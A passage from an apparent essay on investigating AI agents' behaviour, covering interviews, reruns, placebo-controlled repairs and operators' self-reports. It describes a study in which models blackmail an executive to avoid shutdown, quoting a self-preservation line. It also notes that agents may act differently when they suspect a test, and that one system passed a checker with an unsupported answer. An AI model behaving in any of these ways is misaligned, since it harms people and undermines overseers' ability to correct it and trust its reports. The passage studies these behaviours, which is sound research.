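The other anecdote comes from *Field note*, a post on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor. Its author had two agents build a game, rejected the first version and questioned both agents after the repair. The agent that wrote the code said that a rule in its brief had been unclear, and that it had guessed when it should have asked. The files could show that the brief was unclear and that the agent didn't ask, but not whether it had noticed the problem at the time. The rejection had already shown where the fault was before the interview, so an outsider with the same files could have written the same explanation. The author calls it only one data point.

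None of these is a validated protocol for interviewing an agent. To validate one, researchers would have to compare agents' answers with independently established causes of the agents' behavior, and show that the interview produced more true answers than a plain question did.

### A short interview with the refund agent

The invented interview below uses the parts of the human methods that still make sense. The investigator loads the original transcript into the same version of the model, leaving out anything written after the payment. She first writes down her own explanation, then puts each question to a fresh copy so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

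| Question | The agent's answer | Can she check it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do, in order? | Read the email, opened the policy, fetched the order record, paid, replied. | Yes, against the transcript. |
| What did you know when you opened the policy? | That the customer wanted to return a kettle on day 36 and was angry. | Partly. The transcript shows what text the agent had, but not what it used. |
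| What else did you consider doing? | Offering store credit or asking the manager. | Partly. She can look for both options in the chain of thought, if the software kept it. |
| How do you usually treat late parcels? | I always count the 30 days from delivery. | Yes, against its earlier refunds, if there are enough late parcels among them. |
| Which facts mattered most to the payment? | The delivery on day 13. | Not from the transcript. She would have to change the facts and rerun the case. |
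| With everything else the same, what is the latest delivery date that would have made you refuse? | Day 5. | Only by rerunning the case with different dates. |
| Didn't the threat of a bad review sway you? | Yes, on reflection it may have played a part. | Not as it stands. The question suggested the answer, so she should ask other copies with the opposite slant and then rerun the case without the threat. |

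Anyone who had read the agent's stated rule could have worked out the answer "day 5" by arithmetic, so the answer does not show self-knowledge. The customer wrote on day 36, when a parcel delivered on day 6 would have been exactly 30 days old and one delivered on day 5 would have been 31. The answer is still useful because it is precise enough to test. If the agent refuses a refund when the parcel arrives on day 10, or pays when it arrives on day 2, it was not following the rule it gave.

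The clerk could be wrong about the order of her own actions, and the shop might have no record to check her account against. But if asked what she noticed, she might mention the argument with the courier, which no file contains and the investigator would never have thought to ask about. Interviewing the agent is unlikely to reveal such a fact, because the transcript already contains what the agent read during the run.

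## Rerunning and altering the task

To check the agent's answers to what-if questions, the investigator has to rerun the task, which means having the agent repeat it from the start or from a restored point to see how its behaviour varies. A fresh copy of the agent has no memory of the first run. An interview with the clerk can't do the same, because she would remember the kettle email if the investigator handed it to her again, and nobody can put her back in the shop that afternoon with the same queue.

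An investigator can rerun a task in three ways:

- Repeat the whole task. She gives the agent the customer's email and lets it work from the beginning, perhaps twenty times. This shows how often it pays.
- Continue from a restored midpoint. She returns the agent to the moment when it had read the email and the policy but not the order record, and lets it carry on. The earlier steps stay as they were, so this shows how open the outcome still was at that moment.
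- Change one feature first. She removes the threat, or replaces one of the agent's actions, and then lets it run from the start or from the midpoint. Such a change is called a perturbation.

Only a perturbation tests a reason. Its results mean little, though, until the investigator knows how much the agent varies when she changes nothing.

### How much an agent varies when nothing changes

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as searching email or booking a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the order in which a model used its tools and 0.69 for the details it entered into them. For deliberately vague requests, such as help in preparing for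 tomorrow's meetings, the similarity of the details fell to 0.52. When two runs diverged, 60 percent did so within the first two steps. The final messages almost never matched word for word, even when the actions were the same, so a difference in wording between two closing notes from a refund agent doesn't show that it worked differently.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones vary too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers 15 models released up to mid-2026 and includes customer-service tasks in which agents issue refunds. Over five runs of each task, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and they often failed on a repeat of a task they could solve. In an expense-claim task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

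Some of this variation is deliberate, but setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. One agent at temperature zero solved 19.8 percent of its tasks in its worst run through the test and 25.2 percent in its best. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, which depend partly on how the server groups requests, can change one fragment of text, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that fragment. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

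Variation between reruns can also warn that an agent has failed. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared how well agreement between an agent's reruns and the agent's stated confidence predicted which tasks it had failed. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74 across three models, and stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55. A shop deciding which refunds to check would therefore probably learn more from running a case several times than from asking the agent how sure it was.

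### Repairs that happen by luck

An agent's results can vary between runs, so an investigator can easily mistake a success that would have happened anyway for evidence that a diagnosis was right. Suppose an investigator decides that an agent failed because it misread the policy, clarifies the policy and runs the task again. The agent succeeds, but it might also have succeeded with the old policy.

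Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often this happens. They gave 200 web tasks to three systems in which several AI agents work together, and collected 536 failures. Starting over without guidance, with up to three attempts, repaired 6.90 percent of them. Showing the system its failed answer and asking it to look for mistakes repaired 4.29 percent, and adding a second agent as a critic repaired 3.73 percent. The advice did no better than starting over, and a study that tested only the advice might have credited it with every repair.

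In one of the repairs, the system gave the accepted answer without finding the evidence for it. The task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the system could not extract the weather records from the web pages. On an unguided rerun it answered 30 percent, with a note that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the checker counted this as a success.

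### ReplayRCA: subtracting a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with lucky repairs by adding a control. They use a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The test works as follows:

1. An agent, called the worker, attempts a task and fails. Software decides this by comparing the final records with the correct ones.
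2. Another model, the diagnoser, reads the whole transcript and learns that the run failed, but not why. It names one step and one action that the worker should have taken there instead.
3. The software restores the office to its exact state before that step. To verify this, it repeats every earlier action and checks that each result matches the original.
4. It carries out the new action, shows the worker the result and lets the worker continue alone. It does this five times.
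5. It restores the same point five more times and carries out the worker's original action instead. This is the placebo, and it shows how often the worker would have recovered without help.
6. It subtracts the second success rate from the first. Canale and Soulis call the difference causal repair.

With five continuations of each kind, the formula is:

causal repair = (successes after the new action ÷ 5) − (successes after the original action ÷ 5)

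If the worker succeeds in 4 of 5 continuations after the new action and in 1 of 5 after the original one, causal repair is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 points. Two diagnosers got this result by replacing an email in a run where the worker had failed to send a customer complete information about his compensation. A third diagnoser instead changed the step before the email, altering the amount of a small refund. The worker then failed in all five continuations, compared with 3 successes in 5 after its original action, so this diagnosis scored −60 points. Without the placebo, the diagnosis would have looked useless rather than harmful.

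Across the whole test, the worker succeeded 27.7 percent of the time after a placebo, in which the researchers picked a step at random and replayed the worker's own action. Without that comparison, those successes could have been credited to a diagnoser that offered nothing but a restart.

Canale and Soulis used only stable failures, meaning that the worker failed at least two of three attempts at the task and then succeeded in at most one of five continuations from an early point in the run. This left 62 failures, which 13 models diagnosed. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 63. But after correction for the 78 pairwise comparisons, none of the differences between models was statistically significant, so the test doesn't reliably rank them.

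In a second version, the model supervises a run live. It sees the run so far before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and may replace one action in the whole run. The researchers don't tell it whether the run will fail, and they mix in runs that would have succeeded. Four models took both roles on the same 62 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards but only 30.6 when it supervised, a gap of 14.5 points before rounding. The other three showed no significant gap.

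GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions tended to come early, and 81 percent of them made the worker read something, such as an order or a document, after which it could still make its original mistake. When the model knew that the run had failed, it more often placed the correction where the mistake was. This resembles the effect of hindsight on people, so the shop has reason not to take a good explanation afterwards as proof that the same model would have spotted the problem in time.

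*ReplayRCA* is a preprint, and its results come from small worker models in one simulated office. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash. It failed consistently on only three of 210 first attempts at tasks, and when they restarted those runs, it succeeded at least 60 percent of the time. As agents improve, more of their failures may happen by chance in a single run, and this method cannot score such failures.

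A successful repair also doesn't show where the trouble began. Canale and Soulis give the example of a worker that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could repair the run. The score accepts both repairs, but only the skipped policy explains why the worker went wrong.

Still, unlike interviews, this method gives no credit for fluency. Each diagnoser also writes up to three sentences on what went wrong, but the score ignores them. An investigator could test the refund agent the same way by asking it which of its own steps mattered most, replacing that step and watching what happens. Causal repair scores only whether a change works, while Normalized Simulatability Gain scores how much an explanation helps a reader predict the agent.

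### Removing a reason from the chain of thought

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used reruns in *Thought Branches* to test reasons that a model had written down before it acted. They borrowed a well-known fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant reads that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their chains of thought may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and a reader would naturally conclude that the model blackmailed him to survive.

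The researchers took 20 chains of thought that had led to blackmail from each of four models, and tested them sentence by sentence:

1. They cut the chain of thought just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times.
2. They looked for continuations that expressed a different idea at that point. Models often bring a deleted idea back a few lines later, so the researchers cut and regenerated the text until the idea stayed away.
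3. They compared how these continuations ended with how the model behaved when the sentence was present. The possible endings ranged from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove, and stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed what the models did. The effect was about 0.001 to 0.003 on a measure of the difference between two sets of outcomes, where 0 means no difference. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about self-preservation are more like post-hoc rationalizations than causes.

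This is good evidence about the sentences but weaker about the motive. The emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the model's context in every continuation, so they could have influenced the decision even when the model didn't write about survival. To find out whether the shutdown mattered, a researcher would have to remove those emails. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding from a few specific prompts, and accept that what happens inside the model may differ from what it writes.

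A second experiment shows why it can be misleading to test one sentence at a time. The researchers took chains of thought that had been influenced by a hint but never mentioned it. They then asked the same question without the hint and copied in the chain of thought one sentence at a time. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. A threat could affect the refund agent in the same way, making each step of its reasoning slightly more generous. Deleting any one sentence of that reasoning would then have little effect, even though deleting the threat from the email would have a large one.

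The effect of an edit also depends on where the inserted text comes from. In the blackmail scenario, sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or took from elsewhere had little effect on the decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model generated at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. Hand-written insertions can also have a strong effect, as the reasons that Hao and colleagues planted changed most of the models' lists. But if an investigator inserts a clumsy sentence and the output doesn't change, the model may have ignored the sentence.

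### Testing the agent's claim about a memo

Suppose the refund agent had given a different explanation for the kettle. The shop's files contain a memo about a courier strike, which asks staff to be understanding about late parcels. The agent tells the investigator that the memo decided the case. She can test this claim as follows:

1. She checks the transcript. If the agent never opened the memo before it paid, the explanation is false and she can stop.
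2. She builds a copy of the shop's systems, with the order record as it stood that day and a payment tool that records refunds without sending money.
3. She restores the run to the moment just before the agent opened the memo. A later point would not do, because the agent may have repeated the memo's contents in its working.
4. She replaces the memo with an unrelated note of about the same length, perhaps on parking. If she deleted the file, the agent would get an error message, which would be a second change.
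5. She lets the agent continue twenty times with the note and twenty times with the original memo, and counts the full refunds.

The twenty runs with the original memo serve the same purpose as the placebo. To find out why agents fail on long tasks, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, use a version of this comparison that needs less compute. They also hold the earlier steps fixed and edit what the model sees at one decision, but they compare only repeated samples of that decision. They don't rerun the full task, partly because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

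The table gives some invented results and how the investigator might read them.

| Full refunds with the memo | Full refunds with the unrelated note | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 3 of 20 | The memo makes a large difference to what the agent does in this case. |
| 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | The agent would probably have paid without the memo. |
| 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | The agent could go either way, and the difference could easily be chance. |
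| 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The agent usually refuses, so the refund was an unusual run and the memo does not account for it. |

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. An agent that gives the refund in 18 of 20 runs could have a true refund rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. Even 15 refunds in 20 runs with the memo and 9 in 20 without it would leave some doubt that the memo mattered, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if it made no difference.

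If the agent pays almost every time with or without the memo, its explanation may still be partly right. The memo and the customer's threat might each be enough to produce a refund, so removing only one would not stop it. The investigator would have to remove both to test this. If the agent then refuses, she can restore them one at a time to see whether each is enough alone.

A large difference also leaves open whether the memo affects the agent only when the customer makes a threat. If so, the agent's explanation is incomplete. To find out, the investigator would repeat the comparison with a polite email. She should write several versions of it, because *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that many models are sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. With only one version, she couldn't tell whether the agent responded to the missing threat or to the new phrasing.

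The agent's explanation is useful here even if it turns out to be wrong. The case contains dozens of features that might have mattered, too many for the investigator to test them all. The agent named the memo, so she can test that first. She should also test the threat, which the agent did not mention, because its explanation may be incomplete.

### What reruns cannot settle

Reruns show what the agent tends to do, but the investigator asked why it refunded one kettle on one afternoon. Suppose it pays the refund in 19 of 20 runs with the memo and in 3 of 20 without it. The memo clearly matters in general, but perhaps three of the 19 refunds would have happened without it, and the counts don't show whether the real refund would have too. Knowing the tendency may be enough for the manager, but not for someone who has to explain why this customer got her money.

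Restoring a run to a later point keeps the rerun closer to the original event, because more of what happened stays fixed. Luan and colleagues found that a full rerun reproduced the same failure 67.97 percent of the time, while restoring the run up to the point of failure raised this to 80.78 percent. The advantage was largest when they could restore nine or more steps. But restoring a later point leaves less to test. If the agent has already read the memo and written about it by that point, the investigator can't see what it would have done without the memo.

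One continuation of each kind proves very little. If the agent pays half the time whatever the memo says, a quarter of such pairs will still show it paying with the memo and refusing without it, as if the memo had made the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare single continuations in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, but they do so to train a coding agent. They restore selected moments from a run, try one alternative action at each and compare the result with that of the original run. Errors in single comparisons can average out over the 24,000 runs they use for training, but an investigator studying a single case has no such average to rely on.

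Their method also depends on environments that software can restore reliably and at reasonable cost. That is realistic for a folder of code in a closed test system, but not for much office work. The shop can restore its order records, but it can't unsend an email, make the customer forget a refund or return a colleague to her mood before the agent messaged her. The investigator must replace these people with recorded replies or another model playing the part. Recorded replies stop fitting as soon as the agent writes something new, and a simulated customer may react differently from the real one.

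Outside systems cause similar trouble. In one run that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia had originally returned the requested page, but it refused the request during the replay because it had received too many. This unintentionally changed the situation the agent faced. A shop that wants to rerun its agent's work therefore has to store what every tool returns before it knows which cases will matter.

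The original model may also be unavailable. Developers withdraw models and update those they offer online, sometimes under the same name, and a rerun on a successor is evidence about the successor, not the original. Canale and Soulis note that an open-weight model can be kept fixed, but not one that its developer serves online. If the shop's agent depends on such a service, the shop should rerun important cases promptly.

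Finally, the agent may treat a rerun as a test. It could infer that no real money is at stake from a payment tool that never contacts the bank, or a customer who replies within a second, and might then follow the policy more strictly than usual. The investigator can look in the chain of thought for signs that the agent suspects a test, but finding none proves little. A better check is to rerun the unaltered case first. If the agent behaves quite differently in the copied shop than in comparable real cases, she shouldn't trust the altered runs either.

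### What a study of ordinary successes would need

Most of this research starts from failures because its purpose is to repair agents. Safety-II researchers would want to rerun work that went well, and they would have to change the method in several ways.

They would first need to know whether the success was typical. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. These were hard tasks that the systems usually failed, so many of the original successes were probably lucky, and routine refunds should succeed more consistently. But even in Canale and Soulis's simulated office, only 41 of 65 recorded successes were stable enough to keep, meaning the worker succeeded in at least four of five continuations.

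Canale and Soulis discard the unstable successes as poor test items, but a Safety-II researcher should keep them. A task that an agent completes in three runs out of five is a good place to look for the approximate adjustments that Hollnagel describes. The researcher could compare the three successful runs with the two failures to see what the agent did differently even though the task was the same.

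Stable successes create the opposite problem. If the agent handles a case correctly in all twenty runs, and still does so after a small perturbation, the researcher learns nothing from the success rate. The researcher would also have to record how the agent did the work, including which files it opened, in what order, and whether it had the evidence for its decision. The system that gave the right figure for snow in Chicago would fail the evidence check even though its answer was correct.

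The perturbations should also come from ordinary working life. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that most models coped well when tools failed at random with a probability of 0.2. A Safety-II researcher would mainly want to know how they coped. In the shop, she might make the order record unavailable, leave the order date out of the email, or have the customer mention two parcels, because clerks deal with such things every week. Someone must also decide which altered runs went well. If the manager does this, he should not know which version each run came from.

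With the refund agent, the researcher might choose fifty routine refunds at random and rerun each ten times. Suppose one is for a late parcel, and the agent pays in all ten runs but opens the order record in only six. If the delivery date appears nowhere else, the agent had no information showing that the parcel was late in the other four runs, so lateness cannot explain those four payments.

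## What people say about work they did with an AI tool

Rerunning fifty refunds ten times each takes 500 runs of the agent and a copy of the shop's systems, while asking the person who works with the agent takes a few minutes. Suppose the shop no longer lets the agent pay refunds by itself. The clerk forwards each email to it, the agent looks up the records and proposes a decision with a line of reasons, and the clerk accepts the proposal, changes it or handles the case herself. She is now the agent's operator, the person who gives it work and deals with the results. An investigator who doesn't trust the agent's explanations may turn to her because she was there that afternoon, can remember it, and can answer the kinds of questions researchers have long asked people.

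But she knows firsthand only what she asked for, what came back and what she did with it. The agent opened files and compared dates within a few seconds, and she probably watched none of it. If she says that the agent checked the delivery date and thought a refund was fair, she is inferring the check from the result and repeating the reason from the agent's note. She could learn more from the transcript, but the investigator could read it too.

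### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

An operator can even be wrong about how a tool affected her own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, showed this in a randomised trial for METR. They recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The trial had four steps:

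1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The researchers randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the task, usually while recording the screen, and reported how long it took.
4. After the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

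They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers wanted to know the percentage change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

On average, tasks done with AI took 34 percent longer than tasks done without it. But the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this lowered the estimate to 19 percent. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and they thought it had taken about 80.

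The developers kept track of their time but misjudged the effect of the AI. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24 percent by the times they reported and 25 percent by the length of the recordings. They were also fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so their estimate of its effect was a judgement about a cause, like a shopper's claim that position had no influence on her choice of stockings.

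The developers may have based that judgement on common opinion. Their estimate after the study was close to their forecast before it, and 88 experts in economics and machine learning, who did none of the tasks, also predicted large time savings. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this pattern. The developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor after the study.

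The trial is good evidence that developers' reports can differ from measurements, but poor evidence of how much AI helps developers now. The tools are long out of date, and people who know a project so well have less to gain from help. In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers an estimated 18 percent less time (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

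The follow-up had several problems. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some did other work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken, which made reports of time unreliable too, although they had been accurate in the first study.

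### Costs that the operator doesn't see

*Evolving with AI* (2026), which compared logs from developers' software with a survey, shows other differences between what people do and what they notice. In the logs, developers who used AI typed and deleted significantly more than those who did not. In the survey, developers clearly felt more productive but were ambivalent about most other changes. For example, 53.2 percent saw no change in how often they switched between tasks, while 25.8 percent reported more switching and 21 percent less. The researchers acknowledge that early adopters of AI may differ from other developers, so the extra typing and deleting may not be an effect of the tool.

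Using an AI tool can create extra work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had helped them. Logs collected by Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, showed that review times for the same developers' code were rising steeply. By May 2026, when the company's data covered 22,000 developers, individual gains had persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster.

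We cannot tell from these logs whether AI caused the increases. If it did, a developer could truthfully report finishing more work without knowing about a reviewer's extra hours. Likewise, a clerk who quickly accepts the agent's proposals may never hear from the colleague who answers the customers' complaints about them.

### Remembering whose idea it was

Operators can also forget what came from them and what came from the AI. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with 184 people:

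1. Participants read about problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and entered five ideas for solving each, in a few words. For half of the problems they thought of the ideas themselves, and for the other half they copied them from a chatbot.
2. They wrote a sentence about each idea, either alone or with the chatbot.
3. About a week later, they read these sentences again, mixed with others they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they judged whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and did the same for the wording. They also rated how sure they were.

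| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Confidence about the idea (0 to 100) | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

When people had written their own sentence about a chatbot's idea, they usually claimed the idea as their own, so they were right about its source less than half the time. One reason may be that the test showed them the sentence but not the original idea. More than half of the participants said writing style could help them decide, and a sentence in your own style suggests the idea was yours too. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, because it fell by only about 5 points and hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

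When people had an idea alone and the chatbot helped with the sentence, they made the opposite mistake about a third of the time, crediting the AI with part of the idea. They also claimed to remember 39 percent of new sentences about problems they had worked on.

The ideas were short and had no consequences, so people may remember the origin of a real decision better. But the mixed arrangement is common at work. Suppose the agent first proposed counting the 30 days from delivery, and the clerk agreed and wrote to the customer herself. A month later, she may sincerely describe this as her own habit. The investigator would then record the agent's suggestion as part of the clerk's experience and might advise other clerks to learn from her. The stored proposal would show that the agent had suggested the idea, but not whether the clerk had already thought of it.

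### Pilots surprised by their own aircraft

Airline pilots have worked for decades with automation whose workings they can't fully see. A flight management system can fly a programmed route and sometimes changes mode on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the system then does something the crew did not expect.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to describe times when the aircraft's automation surprised them, and 135 replied. In one case, the aircraft stayed level at the point where it should have started its descent. The crew eventually worked out that they had not corrected the planned altitude in the computer after air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000. Other pilots had no such explanation.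 Twenty-five reports concerned the system's calculation of a descent, which pilots could not picture and therefore could not always anticipate, and 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the survey can't show how common surprises were. Sarter and Woods tested what 20 pilots understood by giving them a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Most handled the routine tasks well. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle is still increasing the power, so a pilot who pulls the throttle levers back must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step. The other four included it, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what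 it prevented.

The pilots were describing a procedure, and some might have done better in a real emergency. Still, the results suggest that operators report surprise more reliably than they explain a system's behaviour. If a pilot says the aircraft surprised her, that is good evidence that it departed from her expectations, and an investigator can use her report to decide which part of the recorded data to examine. Her explanation of the system's behaviour is weaker evidence, even if she handled the situation correctly.

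An operator also can't report a fault she didn't notice. If the agent proposes a refund for a late parcel without opening the order record, the clerk will probably see nothing wrong, because she would have made the same decision herself.

### Borrowed explanations

When the investigator asks why the kettle customer got a refund, the clerk says the parcel came late. If she took this reason from the agent's proposal, it is a borrowed explanation. Her account and the agent's then agree, but both come from one sentence the agent wrote, so the investigator should not count them as independent evidence.

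A person can adopt an AI's reason and sincerely believe it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who saw only an AI's answers to moral questions mostly kept their own opinions. Those who also saw its reasoning changed their judgements and were more satisfied with their answers than the other participants. The researchers interpret this as a real change of mind. They also cite a 2023 study in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its influence on them. A clerk who underestimated an AI tool's influence in this way would tell the investigator that she had made up her own mind.

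Operators seem more likely to borrow an AI's explanation when they haven't looked at the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received an AI's verdict, its level of certainty and an explanation, and could also consult evidence. They agreed with the AI 64 percent of the time when they reported not using the evidence, and 50 percent when they had used it. Those who didn't use the evidence most often said they had relied on the AI's explanation (59 percent), and much less often on their own knowledge (27 percent). However, participants chose whether to check the evidence, so the difference in agreement may reflect which cases they found doubtful.

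An explanation can also draw attention away from the thing it explains. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people planning nurses' shifts with advice from an AI. When the advice came with explanations, they looked at the explanations more and at the shift plan less. They did not accept significantly more of the advice or feel significantly more confident. The researchers suggest that reading the explanation replaced checking the plan. Eye movements are only indirect evidence of that, but a planner who barely looked at the plan can tell an investigator little about it beyond what she read in the AI's advice and explanation.

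The AI reasoning that an operator reads may be an edited version. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) treats the model's full reasoning as too long for participants to read, so the study used a prompt to turn it into three first-person reasons, written as if the model were still deciding. Someone who reads such a text may tell an investigator that she followed the AI's reasoning as it happened, when she read a summary written afterwards.

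Operators don't always repeat the AI's reasons. For *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), two researchers classified the reasons people gave for their decisions after an AI agent had advised them. Most reasons were personal or practical, such as brand loyalty or an old habit of giving to charity, and fewer mentioned the agent. The agent may have had little influence, or people may have overlooked its influence. An account that leaves out the AI therefore doesn't prove that the operator decided alone.

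The agent can also borrow from the operator. If the clerk forwards the email with the comment "late parcel, please refund", the agent is likely to give lateness as its reason. The investigator should check who mentioned the reason first. Mistakes are particularly useful for tracing borrowing. If the agent's note wrongly gives the delivery as day 14 and the clerk also remembers day 14, she probably got it from the note. If she mentions something that isn't in the note, such as a phone call from the courier, she has at least added something of her own.

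### What only the operator can report

The operator is a much better witness to her own side of the work. She knows what she wanted, which may differ from what she typed, and she knows local constraints that nobody has written down. One developer in the METR trial explained that a line of code had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, but "the model doesn't know the data". Someone who read only the transcript might think the developer had rejected a good change.

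A practitioner also knows what she corrected. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. All of them said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56 percent often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reversed every change and solved it without AI. The tool's record would include the failed attempt but might not include the solution or the developer's reason for giving up on AI.

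The gap is widest for work that the operator never gives to the AI, because it leaves no transcript. In METR's follow-up study, 30 to 50 percent of developers said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take him 20 hours by hand. The recorded times alone could not have shown which tasks were missing. The developers' accounts exposed this fault in the measurements, even though measurements in the first study had shown that developers' accounts could be wrong.

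The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose the clerk has stopped forwarding emails from restaurants, because they have their own return terms and the agent keeps applying the ordinary ones. The agent's transcripts now contain only cases it handles well. A manager who reads them may decide the agent no longer needs a clerk, and the restaurants' emails will then go straight to it. The clerk's sorting is the kind of unwritten adjustment that Safety-II researchers want to find, but they would miss it if they studied only the agent's records.

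### Questions that keep to what the operator saw

An investigator can avoid many of these problems by asking what the operator did, read or knew, and using other methods to study the agent's reasons. The questions below would suit the clerk.

| Question | What the investigator can compare the answer with |
|---|---|
| What did you ask the agent to do, and what did you want to happen? | The stored request, for the wording but not the intention. |
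| What did you think the decision should be before you read its proposal? | Any note she made at the time. |
| Which parts of the proposal did you read, and which files did you open yourself? | The shop's record of who opened each file. |
| What did you change, reject or do again by hand? | The differences between the proposal and the final decision. |
| Did the agent do anything you didn't expect? | The transcript at that point. |
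| What did you know about this customer or that day that was not in the files? | Colleagues, the courier or the customer. |
| Which cases do you no longer give to the agent, and what made you stop? | The emails she handled alone, and the earlier runs that went badly. |
| How long did this case take you? | The times at which she opened and closed it. |

The clerk can say what she thought before reading the proposal only if she had already formed a view. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own opinion before they saw an AI's suggestion. The longer they had spent forming that opinion, the less likely they were to change it. People who take longer may simply hold firmer views, but recording an opinion first is still useful. If the clerk writes "refund" or "credit" before she opens each proposal, the investigator doesn't have to rely on her memory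 of whose idea it was.

The last question in the table asks how long one case took because estimating the time saved would require the clerk to imagine doing the work without the agent. METR (2026), in a May description of its survey on AI use, calls surveys "flawed but useful" and says their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Even a simple question about time will be hard for a clerk who deals with three other customers while the agent works.

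The clerk will probably offer reasons for the agent's behaviour. The investigator can then ask whether she saw it happen, read it in the proposal or worked it out herself. If she says the agent paid because the parcel was late, and adds that "it said so in the note", the investigator knows the explanation came from the agent.

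## Agreement between accounts, and when it is corroboration

If a clerk repeats the reason given in the agent's note, the investigator still has only one explanation. Investigators compare accounts because a second person may have noticed something the first missed, and because one person's mistake may show up as a disagreement with the other. Records help in the same way. If the clerk remembers that the parcel came on day 13 and the courier's log has the same date, she is probably right, because whatever might have distorted her memory is unlikely to have put the same wrong date in the log.

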